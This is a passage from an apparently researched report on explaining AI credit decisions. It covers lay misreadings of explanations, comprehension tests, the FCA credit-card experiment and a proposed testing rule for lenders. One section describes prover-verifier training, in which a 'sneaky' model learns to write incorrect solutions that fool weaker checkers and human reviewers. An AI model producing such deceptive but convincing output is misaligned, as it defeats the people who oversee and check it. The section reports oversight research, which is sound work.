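People can also apply an explanation to the wrong system. *Transferable XAI* (2026) describes interviews with 16 students who had learned how one system weighed its inputs and then tended to apply the same reasoning to another. One did mental arithmetic with the first system's weights, although the second system used different ones. Borrowers who receive a full explanation from one lender could easily make the same mistake with the next.

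### Correcting the misreading in conversation

Two years later, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) examined how such mistakes arise and whether a chatbot can correct them. The researchers first interviewed nine lay people about Alex, an imaginary customer who had asked for a higher credit card limit and scored 31. The interviewees saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change with each input. For each explanation, the researchers asked which inputs had mattered most, whether a given input had raised or lowered the score, what would happen if that input increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

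People rarely noticed that no single explanation answers all four questions, and they filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Seven of the nine thought that the inputs mentioned in the counterfactual must be the most important. Four used the attribution to work out which way an input should change. One of them reasoned that three inputs had "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". Following that reasoning, the invented lender's applicant would add a second debt collection account because her first one counted against her.

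Showing people all three explanations at once didn't reliably help, because they stuck with the one they liked and used the others to confirm what they already thought. An ordinary chatbot didn't reliably help either. It answered each question with a suitable explanation but never told people why the first one couldn't answer their question.

The researchers built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot answer their question, then gives them one that can. They tested it on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either attributions or curves. Some had no chatbot, some had one that only pointed out the limits of the explanation, and some had the full version. After practising on two applicants, they answered ten questions about two new applicants without any chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

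| Share of these six questions answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot that points out limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| People who saw curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

This is a large improvement. People also got better at the questions they could answer (from 67.6% to 80.4% with attributions), so the chatbot did not merely teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain may come from practice, since the chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study. They also took the test straight afterwards, and still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

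Like teach-back, the method finds and corrects a particular misunderstanding. But a doctor who uses teach-back checks every patient, whereas the chatbot depends on people asking questions, and a refused applicant who is sure that she should earn more has no reason to ask.

A comprehension test that covers only what a letter contains would miss all these mistakes, so the test should also include a few questions that the letter can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. Correct answers to these questions can still show that the letter is incomplete. If applicants rightly say they can't tell whether a pay rise would have got them the loan, the letter needs a sentence about the cap.

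### Why multiple choice flatters readers

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote a test for people who use a dashboard to check an AI system for unfairness. The system suggests vacancies to job seekers, and the researchers had built biases into its data, for example against women and older people. The dashboard shows four fairness measures for each group and combines them into an overall score. One measure, the impact ratio, divides a group's rate of suggestions by that of the most favoured group. Another, group balance, compares the group's rate with the average.

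The participants were 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers. They took the test after a tutorial and again after using the dashboard. It had nine items of three types:

| Type | Share of marks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 16% | What does an impact ratio of 0.75 mean? | The group gets suggestions at 75% of the most favoured group's rate |
| Prediction | 36% | Group balance goes from 1.3% to −20%. What happens to the overall score? | It falls |
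| Free text | 48% | What does the 78% on this screen mean, and how does the dashboard calculate it? | Half a mark each for four points, such as that a higher number is better |

The typical score was about 40% the first time and 43% the second. The improvement was statistically significant but small.

The test asked about the impact ratio twice. People first chose its meaning from four options or ticked "I don't know", and 40 of the 70 were right. They then had to explain the term in their own words, with the previous question still on the screen. Of the 40 who had picked the right answer, 16 got no marks for their explanation. Many of these 16 had probably guessed the first answer. If everyone who didn't know it, except the four who ticked "I don't know", had picked an option at random, about nine of the 40 would have been right by luck. Others may have recognised the right answer without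 being able to produce it.

Free-text answers are also an imperfect measure of understanding. Of the 30 people who got the multiple-choice question wrong or didn't know, 11 earned full marks for their explanation. They may have known that the ratio compares a group with the most favoured one but misread what 0.75 meant. Bored participants can also score badly regardless of how much they know. When asked to justify an answer, one person wrote only that it was "very clear".

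Answers in people's own words are also harder to mark, as the prescription label study showed. In the experiment with the curves, the two people who sorted the participants' descriptions initially disagreed on 27 of 200. Prediction questions may therefore be the best compromise for a test that a regulator has to defend in court, especially as people can't answer them by copying a phrase from the explanation.

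Verheyden and colleagues also found that people could do a simple task without understanding the measures. When asked to name the most disadvantaged group for an attribute such as age or sex, 42 of the 70 participants answered correctly. Their test scores and their own ratings of their understanding didn't predict who would succeed, but the time they spent did. The dashboard displays each group's scores, so users can find the worst-off group without knowing what the numbers measure. They would need that knowledge to decide which measure should count most.

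### Knowing the subject and knowing AI

The HR employees did no better on the test than the job seekers, although they had passed a short recruitment quiz to enter the study. The designers had chosen the impact ratio partly because it was familiar at the HR company they worked with. With 35 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small advantage, but not a large one. People who were more familiar with fairness measures tended to feel that they understood the dashboard better (a correlation of 0.51), but their familiarity was only weakly related to their scores (0.20). An experienced recruiter may therefore be more confident than a job seeker without understanding the dashboard any better.

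A loan officer and a data scientist could both be experts and still want different explanations of an AI decision. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) separates knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI. People who know the subject well depend less on explanations of single cases, because they can often judge a case from the raw data. They would rather know how the model works overall. People who know AI ask for details of how developers trained and tested the model.

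Knowledge of the subject can protect people from a bad explanation. Baer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people identified birds with the help of an AI. Wrong explanations made them less accurate, and non-experts' accuracy fell most, presumably because experts can see when an explanation doesn't fit the bird. But an expert who recognizes a wrong explanation may still not know how the model works.

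Technical training helps people understand what an explanation contains, but it may not help them notice what is missing. In the 2024 study by Xuan and colleagues, people with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics correctly judged an average of 2.74 of the four statements that the explanation settled, compared with 2.46 for everyone else. They were not significantly better on the statements it left open. People with more education did better on both kinds. These results don't apply directly to specialists, because only 7 of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning.

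Specialists make mistakes too. In their later paper, Xuan and colleagues cite one study that found data scientists widely misusing tools for interpreting models, and another in which practitioners expected feature attributions to provide things they don't. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes an experiment in which an AI agent explained its actions in three ways, one of which was to display numbers without context. People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers more than they should have. Those with the background associated numbers with logical reasoning. Some of the others took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the agent was intelligent.

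AI expertise does help when the question is about how a system was built. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a study in which machine learning experts examined a system's intermediate steps, while other participants preferred a simplified model of the whole. Only the experts gained a better understanding of how the system had learned. An auditor like Sam needs this kind of knowledge, so the finding supports giving him different material from April's.

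To find out how much each kind of expertise contributes, researchers need to give the same explanations to people who have only one kind. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) describes a study that did this with attributions, rules and counterfactuals for a model trained on mushroom data. According to *Dataset resulting from the user study on comprehensibility of explainable AI algorithms* (2024), the three groups were mushroom experts, data science students, and students of the social sciences and humanities, who had neither kind of expertise. The published data are mainly transcripts and themes, which help show how people reason but not what share of each group would pass a test.

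Other comparisons are too small to show much. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes a study of ten novices and ten experts that measured usability and satisfaction rather than understanding. With groups this small, even if eight experts and only five novices had answered a comprehension question correctly, the difference could easily have been chance. According to *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of the field, AI experts hardly appear in studies that assess transparency.

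The evidence on specialists is thin, but it gives no reason to exempt them from testing. A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers or auditors understand an explanation should test them as it would test customers, but with harder questions on different topics.

### When technical experts write for lay readers

People who understand a system may also be bad at judging what others will understand. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 participants in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning to write general information about a device that screens diabetics for eye disease, and to explain a single result from it. The task took about eight hours, and the participants had already attended lectures and a lab session on explaining AI.

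Every participant had to follow a written policy on transparency. In the first experiment, the policy was either one sentence or a detailed list of requirements, with or without a stated purpose. Which version participants received made little difference, and many ignored the policy. In the second, the researchers specified that one text was for the nurses and volunteers who operate the device and the other for patients, and they enforced the policy more strictly. More participants complied with its wording, but most of the explanations were still unsuitable for their intended readers. The most common fault was that participants wrote as if for other developers.

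This result counts against relying on a transparency checklist, because enforcement got more items ticked without making the explanations much better. But the participants were students, not professional designers, and the researchers judged the quality themselves instead of testing the explanations on nurses and patients. The detailed policy even required evidence that the documentation served its purpose. Drug companies get such evidence by testing their leaflets on a few people, and ten interviews with patients would probably have exposed the worst of these explanations too.

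### When every reader knows less than the system

An auditor with enough time and access can usually check an explanation that an applicant can't. If AI systems become better than any human at some kinds of reasoning, auditors won't be able to check explanations of that reasoning either.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write answers that weaker checkers can follow. They call an answer legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any mistake.

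Using maths problems for schoolchildren, researchers first trained a model only to get the right result. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Paid checkers had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round:

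1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round.

Ideally, the game ends with a helpful prover that is always correct and convincing and a verifier that no prover of the same kind can fool, though real models only approach this.

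By the end of the training, the human checkers judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those the model had written before it, and far more of the solutions were correct. The checkers had taken no part in the training, so what made a solution easier for a small model to check also made it easier for people to check.

Training the model to be legible made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. The game also produced a sneaky prover that is good at deceiving people. Its mistakes became harder for the human checkers to spot, although this result comes from a pilot that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

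The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When the two had equal power, the prover solved problems well but again wrote solutions that people struggled to check. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. That would be a problem for people who have to check a far more capable system.

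The experiment also didn't quite test that situation, because the human checkers were short of time rather than knowledge. With ten minutes per problem, most could presumably have worked out the answer themselves.

The method would be difficult to apply to loans, because the training needs problems with known answers, and a lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Legibility also differs from fidelity, because a legible solution lets the reader check the result without necessarily showing how the model reached it. That is fine for a maths problem, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But a refused applicant also needs to know the real reason for the decision, which a legible answer could leave out, as could the court-style justifications that Górski proposes. Kirchner and colleagues themselves compare legible answers to written court opinions.

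Kim and Lee have since found a way to avoid most of the loss of accuracy. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check, without changing the result. In their experiment, which used smaller models, the combination got 56.9% of the problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the 2024 method. They concede that the older method may have done so badly partly because their version didn't let the model reason before writing its solution. They also didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. And because a second model writes the explanation, the explanation could be a less accurate account of how the first model reached its answer.

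Without such training, better models may be harder for weak readers to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) studied 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They cut the reasoning short, gave it to weaker models and measured how well those models could finish the task. The reasoning that helped least came from the best-performing models and from those that used the fewest words.

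*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar forward simulation test, but with a machine as the reader. In one example, the reader is given that some tickets cost $36 and that Sam's change is "50 −", where the text breaks off, and must predict the answer, $14. Because the reader is a machine, researchers can run the test thousands of times for very little money.

Roytburg and Sridhar's results suggest that lenders should be cautious about testing refusal letters this way instead of paying volunteers. Their measure helped to predict whether weak models could check reasoning in maths and logic, but it worked less well for reasoning that depended on facts, and a loan refusal depends on facts such as whose debt is on the file. Even if a small model can follow the arithmetic in the letter, the test may not reveal an applicant's belief that earning more must help.

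## Does understanding an explanation help people spot a wrong decision?

An applicant who understands how a lender reached its decision may still not notice that the decision is wrong. If better understanding doesn't help people catch mistakes, it may be the wrong thing to require. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment published by the FCA, the regulator that introduced the UK's Consumer Duty.

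### Five credit card applications

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five applicant profiles in random order. Each profile came with a message from the lender that gave the decision and explained how an algorithm had helped make it. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes. They accepted or challenged each decision and earned money for right answers.

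The algorithm was a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes/no questions. The researchers had built it from real credit files to predict missed payments. Two of its five decisions were right. It accepted someone with a clean record and refused someone who had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit. The researchers classed the other three decisions, all refusals, as wrong:

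- The applicant's profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message listed one.
- The applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their credit, but the algorithm refused them over a single collection account and considered nothing else.
- The applicant earned £280,000, but the algorithm ignored income and refused them over a late payment and heavy use of credit.

Participants could find the false collection account by comparing two numbers. The other two mistakes were in the algorithm's rule, so people had to judge for themselves whether a refusal made sense.

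The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data list showed six facts about the applicant, including income, next to the average for past applicants and the source of each fact. It warned that the algorithm doesn't always consider all of them.
- The factor list showed only the facts that the algorithm had considered, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
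- The combined explanation added averages and sources to the factor list.
- The fullest explanation also printed the rule, for example that the lender rejects anyone with more than 0.5 collection accounts (in other words, at least one).

Afterwards, participants answered comprehension questions about the correct refusal and rated the information they had received. The table shows the results for the group given the data list and how many percentage points higher or lower the other groups scored.

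| | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged correctly** | | | | |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| False collection account | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal over one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| **Understood** | | | | |
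| Which factor mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| The algorithm's role | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| **Reported** | | | | |
| Having enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Confidence in disagreeing with a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

### Better answers, worse judgement

People who saw the rule knew more about what had affected the decisions, felt better informed and were more confident than those who saw the data list. But they were worse at judging the decisions, and only 31% of them challenged the refusal that ignored an income of £280,000.

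To answer the question about which factor mattered most, people had to identify the change to the profile that would be most likely to get the application accepted, according to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025). A refused applicant needs to know this. But three of the four explanations labelled collection accounts "most important", so people could work out the answer without asking whether one old debt should outweigh everything else.

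The question about the algorithm's role had a different result. Every message explained that the algorithm didn't decide on its own but flagged risky applications for staff. With the rule, only about a third of people knew this, perhaps because a rule that ends in "Reject the application" reads as if the algorithm decides. (A third comprehension question is hard to interpret. The research note describes it as being about collection accounts, while the annex prints a question about income.)

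Participants who challenged a decision also had to pick a reason from a list, because the lender had said it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid one. With the data list, about 31% of people both challenged the refusal that ignored income and picked the right reason, compared with only about 14% with the rule. For the false collection account, the share rose from about 64% with the data list to about 73% with the rule, so the fuller explanation did help people contest an error in the data.

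These group averages show that a lender could rewrite its letter, get better comprehension scores and leave its customers less likely to challenge a bad refusal. They don't show that the individuals who understood most were the worst at spotting mistakes, and attentive people may well have done better at both.

### Why the rule may have made people less critical

Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. One is that having more information to review makes errors harder to see. The other is that when people can see the algorithm's logic, they check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether the logic itself is sound.

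The invented lender's rule shows how the second could happen. Suppose an applicant earns £120,000, uses 30% of her available credit and has one collection account, for an old phone bill. She scores 49 points, one short of the 50 she needs. If the lender prints its rule, she can check the sum, find it correct and accept the refusal without wondering whether 25 points is too much to lose for an old phone bill.

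The amount of information may explain the small differences with the false collection account, where the data list had six rows to check and the factor list had only one. But it can't explain the result for the applicant on £180,000, where the factor list again had one row and people did worse with it. Adding the rule to the combined explanation reduced correct judgements by 12 points for that applicant, 5 points for the applicant whose income the algorithm ignored, and only 2 points for the false collection account. If the extra text were the main problem, it should have made the false account harder to spot too, although that error may have been too obvious for a little more text to matter.

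The data list was also the only explanation that mentioned income. It put the applicant's £280,000 next to an average of £43,166, under a warning that the algorithm might not consider everything, which came close to telling readers that the decision was wrong. The other groups could see the income in the applicant's profile, but the lender's message didn't draw their attention to it. This may be a simpler reason for much of the data list's advantage, but it doesn't explain the additional harm done by the rule, because neither version of the combined explanation mentioned income.

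A further experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could add the rule to some messages and an equally long but irrelevant sentence, such as one about data storage, to others. If length is the problem, both additions should make errors harder to spot. If the rule misdirects people's attention, only the rule should have this effect, and asking people whether the rule is sensible should reduce the harm. A third group could get the rule plus a row reading "Income: £280,000, not considered". If that row helped people spot errors again, lenders could easily improve their letters by adding it.

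### Limits of the credit experiment

In the experiment, 90% of participants caught the false collection account, but a lender should probably expect a lower rate among real applicants. Participants judged invented applicants and were told to treat the profiles as true, so they could be certain that the account was a mistake. A real applicant might not remember whether she had left a bill unpaid two years ago. The algorithm was also much simpler than many real ones, since it used at most four facts to decide any case.

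Every group received an explanation, because the researchers thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision they knew nothing about. The results therefore show that some explanations worked better than others, but not whether any of them was worse than no explanation.

The definition of "wrong" is a bigger problem. The researchers classed a decision as wrong if it differed from their prediction of whether the applicant would miss payments. The applicants were invented, so nobody could check who would have paid. The applicant with £280,000 a year had missed a payment, paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit. A cautious lender might refuse such a person, and participants who accepted the refusal may simply have disagreed with the researchers. But the researchers assigned explanations at random, so the explanations must still have caused the large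 differences between groups.

The mix of decisions makes the overall scores hard to interpret too. Someone who challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80%. About 94% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so most weren't doing this, but that refusal was easy to judge. Because the experiment included no borderline correct refusals, it can't show whether the data list helped people tell good decisions from bad ones or just made them more willing to object.

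### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Earlier experiments found a similar conflict between predicting what a model will do and correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked 3,800 people in the United States to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

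People who saw a formula with just two inputs were best at predicting the model's output. Everyone then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it counted each bathroom in full. People who had seen a formula had the information to see where the model had gone wrong, but their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who hadn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

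The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth experiment among people who got a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. This explanation resembles the first of the two hypotheses about the credit experiment.

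Both remedies suit staff better than applicants. A loan officer can form an opinion before looking at the score, but a refused applicant usually learns of the decision only after the lender has made it. The warning works only if the lender recognises an unusual case, and a lender that can recognise one might do better to send it to a human before refusing the applicant. A general warning isn't enough, since everyone in the FCA experiment knew that the algorithm could make mistakes.

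### Whether explanations help staff reject bad advice

Explanations can mislead staff and professionals even in their own field. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations improved performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made professionals more likely to accept wrong advice. Two of those three still found an improvement overall, which is possible because explanations can also persuade people to accept good advice.

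A study of loan decisions shows both effects. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people, most with no background in machine learning, acted as loan officers. They judged each of ten applicants, then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people got only its advice, while others could also explore explanations on a dashboard or through a chatbot.

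| | Advice only | Dashboard | Simple chatbot | Language model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

Explanations made people much more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one, but people also accepted more good advice, so final accuracy hardly changed. He and colleagues found that people who reported understanding the system better tended to rely on it too much. They also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three factors each person considered most important with the AI's own ranking. The group with the language model chatbot did worst on this measure and gave up the most right answers. Persuasive conversation may therefore be a bigger danger than accurate knowledge of what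 the AI considers.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an average can hide such a problem. Participants got advice that was right three-quarters of the time. When the researchers split the advice up by type of data and added explanations, people followed more of the correct advice (77.4% instead of 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% instead of 43.8%). The overall share of good choices rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because most of the advice was right. If half of it had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the share would have risen only from 55.8% to 56.4%. Because the researchers made both changes at once, these figures don't show how much of the effect came from the explanations.

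Other recent results are similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more, mainly when it was wrong, and didn't improve accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no evidence that adding explanations to the AI's answers improved accuracy on a set of puzzles.

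Expertise gives people some protection against wrong AI decisions, but explanations may weaken that protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers assessed teaching with AI suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online workers were wrong 75.5% of the time. When people saw only the AI's written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

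Staff don't necessarily make better decisions by rejecting more advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, doctors rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. A bank that rewarded loan officers for overriding its system could easily get worse decisions.

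Most of these studies provide little evidence about comprehension. Baer and colleagues point out that earlier work often measures how accurate people and AI are together, so an effect could come from trust rather than understanding. But the studies undermine the assumption that an explanation will make staff better at catching the system's mistakes.

### Which questions predict error detection

Self-reports are the least useful measure in these studies. In the credit experiment, the explanations that made people feel better informed and more confident also made them worse at judging decisions overall. Asking people which factor mattered most is no better a guide to whether they will notice a bad rule. The apartment experiments are a reason not to rely on forward simulation either, since someone can predict a model perfectly and still share its mistakes.

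The question about the algorithm's role offers slightly better evidence that understanding helps people judge decisions. The group that saw the rule scored lowest on both this question and judging decisions. But the combined explanation made judgement worse while barely affecting understanding of the algorithm's role, and four groups are too few to establish a pattern.

Requiring comprehension does make sense for errors in the data. A test could give readers a profile and a letter that disagree on one fact, then ask them to find the discrepancy and say what they would tell the lender. This would measure the skill an applicant needs to dispute a false record, which most people in the credit experiment had.

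The only dependable way to test whether people can spot mistakes in the rule is to ask them whether particular decisions are right. The test needs several wrong decisions and several correct refusals, some of them borderline, so that people can't pass by objecting to everything or accepting everything. It should report the scores for wrong decisions and correct refusals separately, because an average can improve while people get worse at catching mistakes. It should also ask people for their reasons, since a lender can dismiss an objection that doesn't identify the fault.

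Such a test needs correct answers, and the credit experiment shows how hard these are to establish when nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. Lenders could use past loans whose outcome they know, but a single default doesn't prove that it was wrong to lend. An auditor with thousands of past loans is usually better placed to find a bad rule than a refused applicant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between helping people understand an AI system and encouraging them to consider the evidence for themselves. The apartment experiments favour the second approach for staff who have to catch bad decisions one at a time, at least as far as having them make their own estimate first.

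## Could comprehension tests replace transparency checklists?

A regulator that required lenders to test their explanations would have to decide who takes the test, what they must be able to do and how many must succeed. The rule below illustrates one set of choices for the invented lender. No regulator has proposed it. It includes numbers because a specific rule is easier to criticize than a general idea.

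### A testing rule for one lender

Suppose the lender sends the applicant who scored 37 points this letter:

> We refused your loan because your credit file shows a debt collection account. Without that account, we would have accepted you. Neither a higher income nor paying off your credit cards would have been enough on its own. If the account isn't yours, you can write to the address below and a member of staff will check. Page 2 shows how we worked out your score.

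Every sentence is true. She would have scored 62 without the account, at most 47 with a higher income and 45 with no credit in use. The points table is on page 2. Loan officers get the table and the applicant's file, and auditors also get the records of past decisions. Each group takes its own test.

| Reader | Task | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which of these would have got this person the loan: earning £80,000, paying off all her credit cards, having no collection account, or none of these? | Having no collection account |
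| Applicant | Compare the letter with the person's own records. Which entry, if any, is wrong? | The collection account (or "none", in a version without a mistake) |
| Applicant | The account belongs to someone else. What should she do? | Write to the lender, say so and ask for a check |
| Loan officer | Predict three decisions: £80,000, one account, 30% of credit in use; the same with 10%; £30,000, no account, 80% | Refusal (49), acceptance (53), refusal (49) |
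| Loan officer | Read eight refused files. Which decisions should you overrule? | The four based on false data, for example where the collection agency has withdrawn the debt |
| Auditor | Recalculate 59 past scores from the original records | The lender's scores, or a correct list of those that don't match |
| Auditor | What would you need to judge whether 25 points is the right penalty? | Repayment figures for borrowers with and without collection accounts |

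The first question uses an income that isn't in the letter, so that nobody can answer just by matching words. Half the applicants get records that agree with the letter, because otherwise "something is wrong" would always be the correct answer. Applicants can choose "don't know", but it counts as wrong. A blank also counts as wrong, as it did in the FCA's credit experiment. The regulator could add a question that can't be answered from the letter, such as whether another lender would accept the applicant, to catch the overreading that Xuan and colleagues found.

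A loan officer must get all three predictions right, because the first two check for different misreadings of the points table. On the eight files, the officer must correctly identify at least three of the four bad decisions and at least three of the four good ones. Someone who overrules every decision fails, and someone who tosses a coin passes this part about 10% of the time. The bad decisions all involve false data so that the correct answers are beyond dispute.

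### How many readers have to succeed

For applicants, say the regulator wants to be 95% confident that more than 80% of a group understands each point. The lender then needs a result so good that a letter only 80% of people understood would achieve it less than 5% of the time. With 20 readers, such a letter would get 20 right answers about 1% of the time, but 19 or more about 7% of the time. So all 20 must answer correctly. With 50 readers, 45 must. (The 16 out of 20 that EU regulators accept for a medicine leaflet falls well short of this.)

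Guessing raises the bar for multiple-choice questions. If a share *k* of readers knows the answer and everyone else picks one of four options at random, the share of right answers is

*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

When 80% of the answers are right, *k* is only 73%. To show that 80% knew, the lender has to show that more than 85% of the answers would be right. Corrections like this can be large. *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* (Panda, 2026) quotes results from a well-known test of chart reading, where correcting for guessing lowered the average score from 34.7 to 27.5 out of 54.

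| Readers | Right answers needed, open question | Right answers needed, four options | Chance of passing one open question if 90% understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 45 | 47 | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 92 | 88% |
| 200 | 170 | 179 | 99% |

The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random, and many won't. An applicant convinced that a pay rise would help will pick £80,000 every time, so the true figure in the example is somewhere between 73% and 80%. Making the correction still seems right, since the lender can avoid it by asking an open question and paying someone to mark the answers.

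The last column shows that lenders with good letters can fail small tests by chance. If 90% of people understand a lender's letter, the lender would still fail a 20-reader test seven times out of eight, so it has reason to prefer a larger test.

Loan officers and auditors need a different kind of pass mark, one that each person must meet. A bank chooses its officers and can test all of them, so each officer should have to pass before working with the system. If only 80% of them understood it, some applicants' files would go to officers who didn't.

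There are too few auditors to report results as percentages of them, so two auditors separately use the documentation to score the same 59 randomly chosen files. If all their scores match the lender's, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the lender's scores depart from the documented rule, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If the auditors agree with each other but not with the lender, the documentation probably doesn't describe the system. If they disagree with each other, the documentation is probably unclear.

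### What an average can hide

Imagine that the lender tests its letter on 200 people, 60 of whom have weak reading or number skills, which is close to the OECD's figure of nearly one adult in three. Among the 140 stronger readers, 136 answer an open question correctly, as do 34 of the 60 weaker readers. The total of 170 is exactly enough to pass, even though more than four in ten of the weaker readers misunderstood the letter.

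A rewrite can also raise average comprehension without helping the people who need help most, as happened with the 14-page consent form for the stroke drug trial.

The alternative is a pass mark for each group. The lender would test 200 people with weak skills and 200 others. In each group, at least 170 people would have to answer the open questions correctly, and at least 179 the multiple-choice one. Looking at weak readers separately has some precedent. According to The Tan Sheet's *In Switch Label Studies, FDA Carefully Reads Data On Low-Literacy Consumers*, an FDA social scientist told companies to include weak readers in studies of drug labels.

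With three questions and two groups, the lender now has six chances to fail. If 90% of each group understood each point, and the six results were independent, the letter would pass nearly nine times out of ten. With only 100 people in each group, it would pass about a quarter of the time. Every group the regulator adds, such as older people or those with limited English, makes the letter more likely to fail by chance, so two groups may be the practical limit.

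The bigger worry is that no letter will get 80% of the weakest readers to pass the test. In the prescription label study, only 35% of the least literate patients could count out a day's pills. The rule therefore needs to specify what happens after, for instance, three failed rewrites. The lender could simplify its scoring, or offer weaker readers a phone call in which someone explains the refusal and checks what they understood. It shouldn't be allowed to drop these readers from the test. Turning away customers who read badly wouldn't improve its score, because the test uses volunteers, not the lender's own applicants.

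Testing volunteers is still open to Willis's objection that people read more carefully in a test than in life. Asking the same questions each year of 200 applicants who were actually refused would partly answer it.

### One explanation or several layers

The lender could send a single document to applicants, officers and auditors. They would then all be arguing about the same text, which helps when an applicant's complaint reaches a judge. But the document would have to contain what auditors need, and few applicants would finish it.

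Layers avoid this by putting the short letter first, then the points table, then the technical file. Many people will stop at the top layer, so it must be good enough by itself. Applicants should be able to answer their three questions from the first page. Layers also need care because, in Xuan and colleagues' interviews, people who got more explanations often used them to confirm their first misreading.

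A lender might go further and write a different version for each kind of reader. Two recent studies give mixed support for this. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested explanations of recommendations arranged in different orders. When the order was based on the user's past behaviour, people answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 64–73% for the other orders. But a lender usually has no record of how a new applicant reads explanations.

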